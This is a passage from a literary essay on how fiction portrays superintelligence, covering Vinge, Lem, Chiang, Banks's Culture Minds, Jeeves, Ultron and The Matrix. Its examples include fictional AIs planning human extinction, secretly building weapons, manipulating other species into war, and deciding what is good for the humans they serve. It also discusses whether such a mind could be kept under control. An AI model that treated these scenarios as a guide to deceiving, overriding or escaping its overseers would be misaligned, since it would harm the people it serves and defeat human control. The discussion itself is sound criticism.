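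The Power's other mistake is harder to excuse. Readers may wonder why it had not read the inventory sooner, or taken more interest in the freighter full of children that also got away. Vinge explains that a rival intelligence in the archive had built blind spots into the Power. This keeps the Power's intelligence believable, because only something of its own kind could have fooled it so badly. It also attributes the decisive trick to another mind that readers never see at work.

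Vinge then describes the Power's reaction as elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. He hedges by writing "Try emotions" and says the feelings are both more and less than a human would have. But a man who had just missed being hit by a bus would feel the same things. Vinge cut a line from his draft, "But what emotion does a fungus need?", because it clashed with his description of the Countermeasure. That line would have suited the Blight better than the list of emotions does.

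Clute describes the Blight as having only one goal, to transform the entire galaxy into more of itself. Revealing this goal is consistent with Vinge's Principle because, as with Deep Blue, it lets readers predict the result but not the moves. But readers can also judge whether each of the Blight's actions serves the goal.

The notes show that Vinge knew this was a risk. In the prologue, the newborn Power breaks into a ship with a feeble laser, but the Blight's whole fleet later fails to break into the heroes' ship. Vinge worried that some readers would see this as inconsistent, but decided to leave it as it was. He also wrote that the Power must not learn in the prologue that the Countermeasure had escaped, or it would be too well prepared later. In another note, he supposes that the Power works out the deception "off stage". An author can easily keep a Power's successful reasoning off stage,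 but has to show the reader its errors because the plot depends on them.

The ending also shows what a superior mind's invention does without explaining how it works. Pham activates the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light-years and engulfs the Blight. Readers already know what the Slow Zone does to superhuman minds, so they can see why this works, but neither they nor the human characters know how anybody could move the boundary. The characters deliver a weapon that a greater mind designed, and it kills trillions in the other civilisations it engulfs.

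### Golem XIV stops talking

In *Golem XIV*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem depicts a machine that has paused its own development for a while, because it could no longer talk to people if it became more intelligent. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the complete version in 1981. The book takes the form of a volume of lectures by the machine, a military computer, with introductory material, advice for people attending its talks for the first time, and an afterword dated 2047. The Pentagon built Golem to help fight wars, but Golem lost interest when it found that the military's requirements were logically inconsistent.

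Golem's pause explains why a superintelligence should sound like a very clever essayist. In the first lecture, Golem argues that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, rather than the code existing for their sake. Lem's version of this idea is impressive because it dates from 1973, three years before Richard Dawkins made a similar view of evolution famous in *The Selfish Gene*, but it is still an idea that a human had.

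If a passage seems weak, a reader can suppose that Golem has simplified it for the audience, much as Beresford's readers can blame his narrator's notes. But Lem takes a bigger risk than Beresford, who leaves out Victor Stott's six-hour speech, because he writes out Golem's lectures at length and any reader can argue with them.

Lem also disagrees with Vinge about what a superior mind could teach us. Golem's listeners miss a great deal but learn something, so they are between Vinge's goldfish and his Mark Twain.

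Lem suggests what lies above Golem by adding a second computer, Honest Annie, whose abilities far exceed Golem's. Readers know Honest Annie mainly from what Golem tells them, which makes Golem an observer narrator like Dr Watson or Fido, but a superintelligent one. Because Golem is already far above us, readers get some idea of how far above us Honest Annie is without hearing a word from it.

According to the afterword, one of the editors had planned a third part, made up of Golem's answers to yes-or-no questions, but Golem stopped communicating before he could add it. Nobody knows why. Golem may have resumed its development and gone beyond human reach, or it may have broken down. A silent computer looks the same in either case, but readers favour the first explanation because the lectures have already convinced them that Golem is intelligent. If Lem had left out the lectures, readers would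 have had no reason to prefer that explanation.

### A scientific journal with no discoveries

Nine years after "Understand", Ted Chiang published "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), which leaves out even the lectures. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. The editor begins by noting that twenty-five years have passed since anyone last submitted a report of original research.

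Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't use. Journals print translations into human language, but these puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some scientists have given up. Others have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts, to make sense of the metahumans' work.

Some of Chiang's human scientists study the translated papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one person's reading of ten-year-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn which physical principles they use. The most speculative group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. They are arguing about neutrinos from a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert, detected with a portable metahuman instrument that humans do not understand.

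This distinguishes more degrees of not understanding than Vinge's goldfish analogy does. Chiang's scientists couldn't have made the discovery about tissue compatibility, but after ten years they can understand part of it and test whether they have understood it correctly. Checking is easier than discovering here, as it was with the factors of 8,051. With the neutrino detector, they can use a result without understanding it. They can't even say what the collider's owners are trying to do.

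Chiang never has to invent a metahuman discovery in any detail. He mentions "tissue compatibility" only as a subject and a pattern of neutrinos only as a puzzle. The lack of detail is natural in an editorial, since an editor writing for specialists would not explain results they already know.

The editor is a more interesting character than the metahumans. He or she defends human research partly by arguing that metahumans may overlook things people care about. For example, a gradual treatment might let adults raise their intelligence to the metahuman level, and this "might not even occur to metahumans to explore". Minds so far ahead seem unlikely to miss this, but a proud profession would want to believe they might. Because the doubtful reasoning is a human's, it doesn't make the metahumans less convincing. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, by contrast, the Blight makes a doubtful decision and is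 less convincing as a result.

### What readers can learn from an unseen mind

An author who shows nothing of a superior mind can't be wrong about it, but can't teach readers much about it either. If secretive aliens instead of metahumans had taken over research in Chiang's story, he could have kept most of the editorial, apart from the passages about metahuman children. If aliens had emptied the Earth in *Marooned in Realtime*, Brierson's investigation could have gone on almost unchanged. Readers can't learn anything particular about superhuman intelligence from the details that would stay the same.

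Staying with the superior minds for longer does not entirely solve the problem. Vinge told Lightspeed that Charles Stross's *Accelerando* was probably the most courageous walk into the Singularity, because it follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. But according to Vinge, Stross said that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming the future would be like that.

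A defender of offstage minds can reply that these stories are about the people who have to live with something they can't understand, not the mind itself, and that human authors know a lot about people. In Reason, Vinge says that science fiction almost always reflects its author's present. He also compares its role for humanity to that of dreams for a sleeper. Most dreams are nonsense, he says, but sometimes we wake up realising that we have underestimated a threat or a possibility.

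Chiang's story supports this reply well. Parents in it can have a metahuman child only by choosing gene therapy before the embryo's brain begins to form. They must then either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it, which would be a cruel deprivation. The editor reports that the share of parents choosing the therapy has fallen almost to zero. A reader may doubt that, because many parents already send children to distant schools and into professions the parents don't understand, and some would surely accept the separation for the sake of the child's abilities. Readers can argue about this prediction from what they know, which they can't do with the neutrinos under the Gobi.

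But the reply has a weakness, because people's response to a superior mind depends on what it does to them. Chiang's editor can worry about the dignity of research because the metahumans have left ordinary people rich and safe. Golem's audience can attend lectures because Golem is willing to give them. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome of the Singularity, and an author who chose that outcome would have no human response left to describe.

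So even authors who keep the superior mind out of sight have usually decided that it will let people live. Vinge avoided relying on this in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by having a law of nature keep the Powers away from most of the galaxy. In the other stories, people survive because the author needed somebody to write about.

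## The Culture's Minds: superintelligences as hosts and butlers

Iain M. Banks kept people in his stories by inventing superintelligences that like having them around. Banks (1954–2013), a Scottish novelist, set most of his science fiction in the Culture, the home civilisation of the hero of *The Player of Games*. Its most powerful citizens are the Minds, artificial intelligences that run its starships and Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats millions of kilometres across. Unlike Vinge's distant Powers, the Minds chat with their passengers, tease one another and choose names such as *Serious Callers Only*.

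*The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes how people can ask a Mind questions and place orders through a device called a terminal, or talk to its avatar, a humanlike body that it controls. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) lists the duties of a Hub, the intelligence at the centre of an Orbital. The Hub looks after transport, manufacturing and maintenance, connects calls, directs passing ships and answers enquiries like a librarian.

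This looks a lot like domestic service, and a reader could easily object that Banks set out to write gods but wrote butlers. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the Minds do in the books.

### A composer and his host

*Look to Windward* (2000) takes place on an Orbital called Masaq', whose Hub is a Mind that fought in a war eight hundred years earlier. Mahrai Ziller, a composer from an alien species called the Chelgrians, lives there. In a conversation that readers have posted to Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, Ziller asks the Hub's avatar why he should bother to write symphonies when a Mind can produce similar music.

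The avatar tells him to think like a mountain climber. People sweat and freeze for days to reach a summit, then find picnickers there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to make the climb, not just see the view.

No human composer could write a Ziller symphony on request, but Banks only has to write the conversation, not the music. A good music teacher could have thought of the avatar's comparison. The comparison is also an incomplete answer, because it returns to the composer's sense of achievement, which Ziller had asked the avatar to leave aside.

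In a darker conversation, the avatar reminds Ziller that its silver body is not the Mind, then describes how the Mind killed people in the war and watched them die. It says a person has perhaps twenty or thirty separate thoughts a second while the Mind has billions, so the Mind saw every death in extreme slow motion. If a person has 25 and the Mind has two billion, the Mind thinks 80 million times as fast, and a one-second pause in the conversation would seem to it like two and a half years.

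That is weak superhumanity on an enormous scale, but speed alone would not be enough for the Hub's job. Banks puts the maximum population of an Orbital at perhaps 50 billion. A mind 80 million times as fast as a person could keep up with 80 million people by attending to them in turn, or one in 625 of that population. To talk to everybody, the Hub would have to think about many things at the same time. No single human could do this, although 50 billion human hosts could do it between them.

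The Hub found killing "absolutely disgusting". It promises to protect the fragile inhabitants of Masaq' for as long as they need it, and to die for them if necessary. Only a Mind could remember the deaths it caused in such detail, but readers might expect the same remorse and promise from a decent old soldier.

Another Chelgrian, Quilan, has come to Masaq' to destroy the Hub. According to *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review on the blog Asking the Wrong Questions, about a tenth of the inhabitants would die in the ensuing chaos. Readers learn only near the end that the Culture already knew about the plot. In an epilogue quoted in the online discussion *What the Hub Mind Said* (Sebmojo, 2012), the narrator explains that the Culture let the attack go ahead behind safeguards, hoping to trace Quilan's secret backers, but failed to trace them.

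Foiling the plot to destroy the Hub in *Look to Windward* finally requires a superior mind, but Banks leaves most of that work off the page. Sherlock Holmes at least explains how he knew Watson had been in Afghanistan. One reader in the discussion recalls feeling a little dismayed that there had never been any real danger. The Hub's death is much more affecting. It is still grieving over the war, and readers can easily understand why it chooses to die with the man sent to destroy it.

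### Ships that gossip

In *Excession* (1996), a black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the Culture's response. A cruel species called the Affront steals some of the Culture's warships, hoping to seize the sphere, and the Gang sends a giant ship, the *Sleeper Service*, to the scene.

The *Sleeper Service* has a reputation as a harmless eccentric. It carries passengers in suspended animation and, with their permission, poses them in scenes from famous paintings and battles. But when it sets off for the sphere, it outruns the ship following it and later releases a huge fleet it has built in secret.

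A clever human could think of hiding a weapon behind a silly hobby, and an author who has decided on the fleet in advance can plant the hobby early. But no human could build the fleet alone and hide it from other Minds for decades, and Banks simply asserts that the *Sleeper Service* did. He makes the assertion exciting by using the pursuing ship, the *Yawning Angel*, as a Dr Watson who is also a Mind, and telling part of the chase from its point of view as it begins to form a horrible suspicion.

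The *Sleeper Service* will help the Gang only if they bring back the former lover of Dajeil, a woman who came to live aboard forty years earlier after he was unfaithful. The ship blames itself for their parting and, like a meddling relative, arranges for him to see her without asking her first. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him, the ship's avatar pulls its feet up onto the seat, hugs its legs and cries out that it brought him all this way just for her.

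The Minds are just as human when they write to one another. A reviewer in HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (44)* enjoys the "rich stew of numbers, text, esoteric syntax, and witty repartee" in their messages. The numbers and syntax make the messages look like machine communication, but people remember the repartee. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns (2026) finds the Minds as fallible, petty and emotional as the biological characters, but on a much bigger scale.

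The scale makes a difference to the story. As Fetlińska points out, people in *Excession* scheme over practical jokes and love affairs, while Minds hide the discovery of whole civilisations from each other. But the motives are the same. Some of the Gang manipulated the Affront into attacking, to give the Culture an excuse for war, and human governments have provoked wars too. In an extract in Goodreads' *Excession Quotes*, Banks writes that a certain ship, had it been human, would have put a hand over its eyes and shaken its head. This lets readers picture the ship as human while reminding them that it is not.

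Banks does suggest there is more to the Minds than this. In their spare time they invent universes with different physical laws and explore them, which he describes as "far beyond the sagacity of the human mind". He compares it to living in a scruffy grey box, tearing a hole in the side and stepping out onto a mountaintop, and adds that even this is only the breath before the first syllable of the story. The forests, lakes and snowfields he describes are things people enjoy looking at, so the passage conveys a human's delight at a larger world but doesn't include any thought a Mind might have there.

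He also includes something superior to the Minds. Nobody in the novel understands whatever lies behind the sphere, and one ship that meets it feels "as stupid and dumb-struck as any muddy savage". Like Lem's Honest Annie, it doesn't have to be shown directly, because readers measure it against a mind they already know to be superhuman.

### Rabbits and fleas

The charge that the Minds resemble butlers combines the question of why such a mind would serve people at all with the question of why its help would take the form of conversation, errands and hospitality. An author could have a good answer to one but not the other.

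Vinge raised the first in his 1993 essay. The mathematician I. J. Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

In *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), Banks similarly says that a human captain commanding a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. His notes on the Culture give the people aboard its ships a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The culture novels as a dystopia* also argues that the Minds treat people more like pets than like independent agents. Banks writes that if the guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ships at least pretend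 to listen. A butler is expected to do more than pretend, so "host" describes a Mind's role better.

Some people who look after rabbits buy the hay, clean the hutch and pay the vet, but they decide what is good for the rabbit, so they are not its tools. Most people don't look after rabbits at all. Unlike rabbits, who had no influence over what people would care about, the Culture's founders had a say in their machines' values.

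The main defence of Banks is that a mind's ability does not determine what it wants, a claim that Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. A mind could be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever they were, so one made to care about people could look after them without being stupid or enslaved.

Banks gives such an explanation in *Look to Windward*, in a passage that Fetlińska quotes. Anyone building a mind that might outgrow its makers would be foolish to build one that loathed them, so the Culture's AIs keep something of the character of the species that created them. Other civilisations have tried to make "perfect" AIs without this inheritance, and these almost immediately Sublime, leaving the material world for good.

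His notes are less helpful on this point. In them he writes that the Culture designs its AIs to want to live, to want to experience and understand things, and to find their existence rewarding. These wants would explain why a Mind explores the galaxy but not why it would care whether Dajeil was happy. He admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, and says only that software design might make them more willing to help. In the Conyers interview he adds that people give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do", but a Mind that only wanted something to do could surely find something more absorbing than looking after people.

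A common objection to stories like this is that they reason backwards. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes people for starting with an outcome they like, such as AIs keeping us around, and then inventing reasons why an AI would want it. Banks did more or less start that way. He told Roberts (2014) that he devised the Culture as a "single-use solution" to the problem of who would employ Zakalwe, a mercenary hero he wanted to put on the side of the good guys.

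But the order in which a novelist has his ideas doesn't make the finished explanation wrong. The same writers say that an AI would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and that for almost every preference something else would be better. This is a strong objection to the idea that a Mind would keep people as amusing company, because it could build far more amusing companions. It doesn't apply to the Hub, which cares about the actual inhabitants of Masaq' and would not accept replacements.

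The defence explains why a Mind would serve people, if readers grant that somebody gave the Minds the right concerns. Banks asks them to take that on trust. He told Conyers that he had "successfully resisted the urge" to explain how the Culture came to combine so much power with so much decency.

Banks does not always stick to the defence. In his notes he considers machines that do nothing but copy themselves until they have used up the universe, and argues that an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. But if ability doesn't settle what a mind wants, a brilliant mind could want only copies of itself and never get bored, as is apparently true of the Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The perfect AIs raise the same difficulty, since they have no inherited values and yet nearly all want to leave, which is odd.

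Their departure, like Vinge's Transcend, removes beings that Banks would otherwise have to describe. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky's essay about the Culture, calls Subliming "a big literary dodge". Another replies that Banks has to dodge because he "can't actually write superintelligences, having only a human brain to run them on."

Later in his essay, Vinge imagines the best outcome we could ask for, in which people who stay as they are receive benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The phrase fairly describes a passenger on a Culture ship who asks for a detour and gets one.

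### Why the help takes the form of conversation

Even a Mind that cares about people has to choose how to help them, and Banks's Minds choose to be charming. Yudkowsky writes that in the Culture you ask a Mind how to get what you want and it helpfully provides it. A defender of Banks can reply that people enjoy conversation and good service, so a mind that wanted them to be happy would supply both. The avatar may also be only a tiny part of the Mind, adjusted to suit the guest. If so, we can learn no more about the Mind's limits from the avatar's ordinary remarks than we can about a parent's limits from baby talk.

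Banks's notes raise a difficulty for this, because he says that machines well below the level of consciousness can do any job in the Culture, and that its AIs would think of a computer running a factory as a glorified calculator. A Mind could therefore leave the calls and errands to simple programs, and would take part in person only if it liked doing so. One ship in *Excession* says it does. It first treated its passengers as a duty, but came to find them fascinating, kept up with its favourites after they left, and exchanged stories with other Minds about whose careers had flourished. This is believable in a mind that inherited some of its character from sociable creatures.

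But a Mind could care about people without being hospitable, just as owners can love their rabbits without spending every evening talking to them. A superintelligence that cared about Dajeil might have secretly arranged, forty years earlier, for her to meet somebody more faithful. A whole Orbital could be run this way, with its inhabitants hardly aware that anyone was looking after them. Such a Mind would be at least as kind as the Hub, but a novelist would have very little to write about, because the Mind would solve every problem before it could become part of the story. Making the Minds hosts gives them a reason to be with people and talk to them.

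Banks told Conyers that he made the Culture's people look much like us partly "to make life easier for myself", because he could then describe expressions and gestures that readers would already understand. An avatar that smiles, bows its head and hugs its knees helps an author in the same way.

The need to suit human guests also can't explain how the Minds behave among themselves. Their messages to one another in *Excession* are as full of sarcasm and hurt pride as anything they say to people. They use Marain, the language they share with the Culture's humans. Two ships sometimes fly side by side to converse rather than exchange the equivalent of letters. Fetlińska remarks on how slow and inefficient this habit, called Fleeting, is.

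The speakers in these messages are annoyed with each other. Readers could treat the messages as Banks's English translation of some unimaginable exchange, but a translation should preserve what the speakers mean, including their annoyance. Banks did tell Conyers that there was some hidden "translation" in the books, though he was talking about gestures.

The inheritance described in *Look to Windward* explains this better, since Minds whose distant makers loved gossip might well love it too. But it doesn't explain why their gossip is only about as clever as that of witty people. If a Mind thinks 80 million times as fast as its makers did, its jokes should have improved more than that. They didn't because Banks had to write them himself.

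### Jeeves

P. G. Wodehouse's Jeeves, a valet rather than a butler, is the most famous servant who is cleverer than his master. His employer, Bertie Wooster, is a rich, kind and rather dim young man who narrates nearly all the stories, which makes him another observer narrator.

In "Jeeves Takes Charge" (1916), Bertie's fiancée, Lady Florence Craye, orders him to steal and destroy his uncle's scandalous memoirs before they reach the publisher. Bertie steals the parcel, hides it and is terrified of being found out. His new valet, Jeeves, posts it to the publisher, and Florence breaks off the engagement. Bertie sacks Jeeves, who then explains that Florence would soon have had Bertie reading Nietzsche, and adds, "You would not enjoy Nietzsche, sir. He is fundamentally unsound." Bertie thinks it over and keeps him on.

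Jeeves serves Bertie much as the Minds serve their passengers. He brings the tea and says "Very good, sir", but he decides for himself what would be good for Bertie. Nobody asks why he helps in this way, because it is his job and Wodehouse doesn't need to imagine a better way for a human valet to help.

The clever move in this story is posting a parcel. It seems brilliant because the narrator is Bertie, who would never have thought of it. Almost any workable scheme also looks brilliant next to Bertie's own plans. In "Scoring Off Jeeves" (1922), he pushes a small boy off a bridge so that a friend can rescue him and impress the boy's sister. The friend fails to turn up, and Bertie ends up engaged to the sister. Jeeves needs only to be cleverer than Bertie, because readers seldom compare him with the cleverest person they know.

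Wodehouse let Jeeves narrate one story, "Bertie Changes His Mind" (1922), and Jeeves seems a little less of a genius in it, more a shrewd man who is willing to lie. Bertie has been thinking of having children about the house, which Jeeves would hate. Jeeves tells the headmistress of a girls' school that Bertie is a celebrated speaker. She has him address the pupils, and the ordeal cures him of his wish. Jeeves also benefits from Wodehouse's preparation, since he can come up in a morning with what Wodehouse planned at length. Wodehouse told an interviewer late in life that he usually had about 400 pages of notes before he began a novel.

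Some of the people in *Excession* make the Minds look wiser by contrast, as Bertie does for Jeeves. Dajeil and her lover have failed to settle a quarrel in forty years, so the ships easily seem mature beside them. Fetlińska finds the two bland and superficial compared with the ships, and suggests that Banks included human characters because readers would feel too estranged without them.

But Banks meant the Culture's people to be clever. He told Conyers that they are all born smart, and that he would be slightly below average among them, despite a high opinion of his own intelligence. So Vinge's Law was a problem for him even before he got to the Minds, because he could not easily write a whole population brighter than himself. Making his human lovers foolish helped to hide this.

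He also did without a dim narrator. One passage of *Excession* gives a warship's thoughts directly. The ship finds weapons beautiful, then reflects that admiring them is a kind of short-sightedness, because what matters about a weapon is its effect on others. These are good thoughts, but an essayist could have had them, and readers can't suppose that a narrator like Bertie has garbled something deeper.

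Ziller is also unlike Bertie. He is proud, quick and hard to impress, and the Hub has to work for its victories over him, which is partly why their conversations are among the best in the series. But the Hub has told him that Minds are "close to gods, and on the far side". Wodehouse never claimed anything like that for Jeeves, who converses just as well.

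## Ultron's plan: when a superintelligence makes mistakes the audience can see

A Culture Mind that talks no better than Jeeves may be keeping things simple for its guests. A villain who wants everybody dead has no such reason to hold back, so the audience will take a poor plan as a sign that he isn't very intelligent.

In the superhero film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), written and directed by Joss Whedon, the inventor Tony Stark completes an artificial intelligence called Ultron to protect the world. Ultron decides that peace requires getting rid of people. He uses a machine to lift a large part of a city into the sky, intending to drop it like the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. He guards it with flying robots, which the heroes defeat mostly in close combat.

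Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this plan in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by far better ones, what Ultron's plan had been. They then asked whether there were more effective ways for him to achieve his stated goals, and it promptly produced a long list.

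This was an informal exercise. The question was leading, and a chatbot asked to improve a plan will usually suggest changes even if the plan is good. GPT-4o also didn't have to carry out its ideas while superheroes tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a different objection, that the model got its ideas from the internet, and they reply that Ultron was evidently not intelligent enough to try reading the internet. This reply is fair because, according to Marvel's *Ultron*, the studio's profile of the character, he has access to every piece of data on Earth.

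### How hard would the city fall?

Viewers had found problems with the plan long before GPT-4o existed. Kyle Hill, the science editor of Nerdist, estimated that the flying piece of city weighs about four trillion kilograms. Captain America remarks that the air is getting thin, so Hill guessed that it starts to fall from about 2,400 metres. The energy of a fall is mass times gravity times height, which gives

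4 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 9.8 × 2,400 ≈ 9.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules,

or about 22 megatons of TNT. That is less than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The dinosaurs' asteroid released nearly 100 million megatons, according to Armagh Planetarium's *The Space Science Behind Avengers*, so it was more than four million times as powerful.

Ultron wanted to go higher, but that would help less than he might hope, because gravity weakens with distance. Gravity alone can bring a falling object to Earth at about 11 kilometres a second at most, however far it falls. Hill calculates that this piece of city would have to hit at 14 kilometres a second to wipe us out, so Ultron would need engines to drive it downwards. Armagh Planetarium assumes a much bigger rock, about six miles across, dropped from 100 kilometres, but finds that the impact would still have at most one per cent of the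 asteroid's destructive power. The planetarium's Heather Taylor calls this "probably not quite a civilisation-ending disaster."

Whedon could answer that the plan works in his world, which also contains a Norse god and a man who turns into a green giant. The characters all accept that the fall would end humanity, and an author can declare that an idea works.

Ultron also fails to hide his plan from an ally who can read minds. He recruits Wanda Maximoff, and he has seen her get inside the Avengers' minds. She doesn't know that he intends to kill everyone, yet he lets her stand nearby while he loads his own mind into a new body. She reads it, discovers the plan and changes sides, along with her brother. Viewers don't need to know any physics to see that Ultron should have sent her out of the room.

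### The visible-mistake test

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a really frightening villain would notice any flaw in his plan that was obvious to the whole audience. By that standard, a depiction of superintelligence contradicts itself if the character misses a clearly better move that a less intelligent person could find with the same information.

A character can pass this test without being perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares call one player *instrumentally efficient* relative to another in some domain if the weaker player can't predict any of the ways the stronger one falls short. The former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes losing moves against Stockfish, but an ordinary player shouldn't expect to find better ones unaided.

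They give a similar example about knowledge. Visiting aliens with millennia more science than ours could not say exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But we shouldn't expect their estimate to be ten per cent too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is, since they can think of anything we can. An author can therefore let a superintelligence be wrong, as long as the audience could not have corrected the mistake.

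How strictly to apply the test depends on how intelligent the author claims the character is. A chess player only moderately better than you will sometimes make a blunder that you correctly recognize. Sherlock Holmes can miss a clue that an alert reader spots and still be clever. But an author who claims that a character is superintelligent gives up this excuse for visible mistakes in almost every domain.

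Viewers can give Ultron's odd moves the benefit of the doubt for a while, as they would Carlsen's. But unlike Carlsen, Ultron has only the reasons Whedon gave him, so if nobody can find a reason for a move once the film is over, there probably wasn't one.

### People as batteries

The machines in the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999) fail the test on a larger scale. They have won a war against humanity and keep people asleep in pods, dreaming that they live in the late twentieth century. Morpheus, a rebel leader, explains that the machines use people as a power source. He says a human body gives off over 25,000 BTUs of heat, which, "combined with a form of fusion", meets all the machines' energy needs.

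Cassidy Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, estimates that a 185-pound person lying in a pod would burn about 1,350 calories a day. That is about 5,400 BTUs a day, or roughly 65 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. If Morpheus means a daily figure, his is nearly five times too high. A bigger problem is that all this energy comes from the person's food. Even if the machines captured all the heat, they would only get back the energy they had put in, and they would also have to run the pods and the dream, so they would do better to burn the food.

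In the same speech, Morpheus mentions that the machines already have fusion. Ward adds that they could have built towers above the clouds that block the Sun. A viewer who remembers from school that energy can't be created can therefore think of a better plan, and the machines must know this physics too if they can build a fusion reactor.

Ward points out that *The Animatrix*, a companion collection of short films, gives the same explanation as Morpheus. This makes it harder to dismiss the bad physics as the mistake of a human who is the machines' enemy. If the mistake were only his, it would be no more of a problem than the doubtful reasoning of the journal editor in Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science".

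In *Why do the machines need humans?* (2009), the screenwriter John August proposed rewriting the speech so that the machines need people's brains, which are slow but can imagine and create in ways that silicon can't. This would have been an improvement, because viewers in 1999 could not have refuted it from what they learned at school. One weakness is that it relies on the old idea that a machine can never be creative.

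### Human feelings in cold machines

The battery mistake comes from ignorance of obvious facts. Other visible mistakes come from human emotions the story never explains, stereotypes about machines, or weaknesses the author adds so people can win.

Unexplained emotions come from anthropomorphism, or thinking about something nonhuman as if it were human. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to the way people predict one another, by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well when the other person is similar, but badly for the bug-eyed monsters on old pulp magazine covers, which were shown carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators found the women attractive and apparently never asked why a giant insect would. A story in which AIs rebel because they resent working without pay has the same fault, unless the author explains how they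 came to care about fairness.

Yudkowsky and Soares use *mechanomorphism* for the opposite habit of thinking of an AI as a "mere machine" that must be rigid, literal and uncreative. Their example is an AI that carries on with its task until it wipes out humanity, never knowing that people would have wanted something else. A mind that is very good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant. It might not care, and an author can write it that way without making a mistake, but a mind that misunderstands a request any child would understand doesn't seem superintelligent.

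The stereotype can mislead experts too. In 1989, eight years before he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov told an interviewer that the idea of a computer becoming world champion was "ridiculous", because a machine would always lack intuition and imagination. A 1966 episode of *Star Trek* rests on the same assumption. The coldly logical Mr Spock loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and complains that Kirk's inspired play is illogical. But Kirk's moves were good because they won, and a really logical player would have considered them.

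Yudkowsky and Soares find both mistakes combined in *The Matrix*, where the machines regard human emotion with disgust. The writer first supposes that a machine made of cold metal must also be emotionally cold, then imagines how it would feel among messy, emotional people. But disgust is an emotion, so a machine without emotions couldn't feel it. Each step seems natural on its own, which is probably why the contradiction is easy to miss.

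Ultron is also emotional, but with better reason. According to Marvel, he came partly from Stark's own brain patterns, which helps explain why he is vain, sarcastic and angry with his maker. Banks explained the sociable Minds of the Culture in much the same way. Whedon deliberately avoided the machine stereotype. In Empire's *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*, he says that Ultron is "not a creature of logic" but a robot who is genuinely disturbed.

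### "Because he'd win"

In an interview quoted in The Mary Sue's *Joss Whedon Talks Changes To Ultron & Why He Couldn't Use Hank Pym*, Whedon says the film had to make Ultron "slightly less omnipotent because he'd win." He adds that Ultron is a character, and not just a tidal wave, because he has weaknesses and needs and cares what people think of him.

Marvel later showed what he meant in "What If... Ultron Won?", a 2021 episode of an animated series. Ultron gets the body he wanted, kills most of the Avengers and launches the world's nuclear missiles, nearly wiping out humanity early in the story. The writers then had to send him into other universes to give him an opponent.

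So Whedon was right that he needed to limit Ultron, and the result pleased some demanding critics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avengers* entry calls the film "perhaps the smartest superhero film yet made", largely because Whedon handles an enormous cast so skilfully. But he could have limited Ultron's resources instead of his judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Carlsen could start a game without a rook and still beat most people. If he gave up enough pieces, the game would be close even though he was still playing brilliantly. Similarly, people could seriously threaten a superintelligence that had one slow computer and no robots, even if it did nothing stupid.

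Taking away a character's judgement is easier for the author. It produces what critics call an idiot plot, which depends on a character doing something stupid when the writer needs it.

### How a superior mind can lose

No amount of intelligence will save a hopeless position. Stockfish with only a king will lose to any child who has learned the standard checkmate with a king and queen. In a story, physical limits can also make a position hopeless, as when Vinge's Blight is too far from an escaping ship for any signal to arrive in time.

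Missing information is another good excuse for a mistake, though authors can overuse it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots kill almost all humans and then find that they can't make more robots, because one of the humans has burned the only copy of the formula. The robots could not have known about the fire, but they could have obtained the formula before killing everyone who understood it.

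Chance can defeat a good plan too. If a superintelligence's plan works 99 times in 100, an author can fairly tell the story of the one time it fails. But if the heroes need three independent pieces of luck that unlikely, their chance of winning is one in a million, and viewers will start to notice the author's help.

A superior mind can also lose to a rival of similar ability, as Leon does in Chiang's "Understand". Ultron's rival is JARVIS, Stark's older AI, who secretly survives Ultron's attack and hides on the internet, where he keeps Ultron away from the nuclear launch codes. Hill considers JARVIS the real hero of the film because he forces Ultron to fall back on dropping a city. The film therefore explains why Ultron didn't use the missiles, but it doesn't answer viewers' questions about Wanda.

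### When a hidden purpose is a fair excuse

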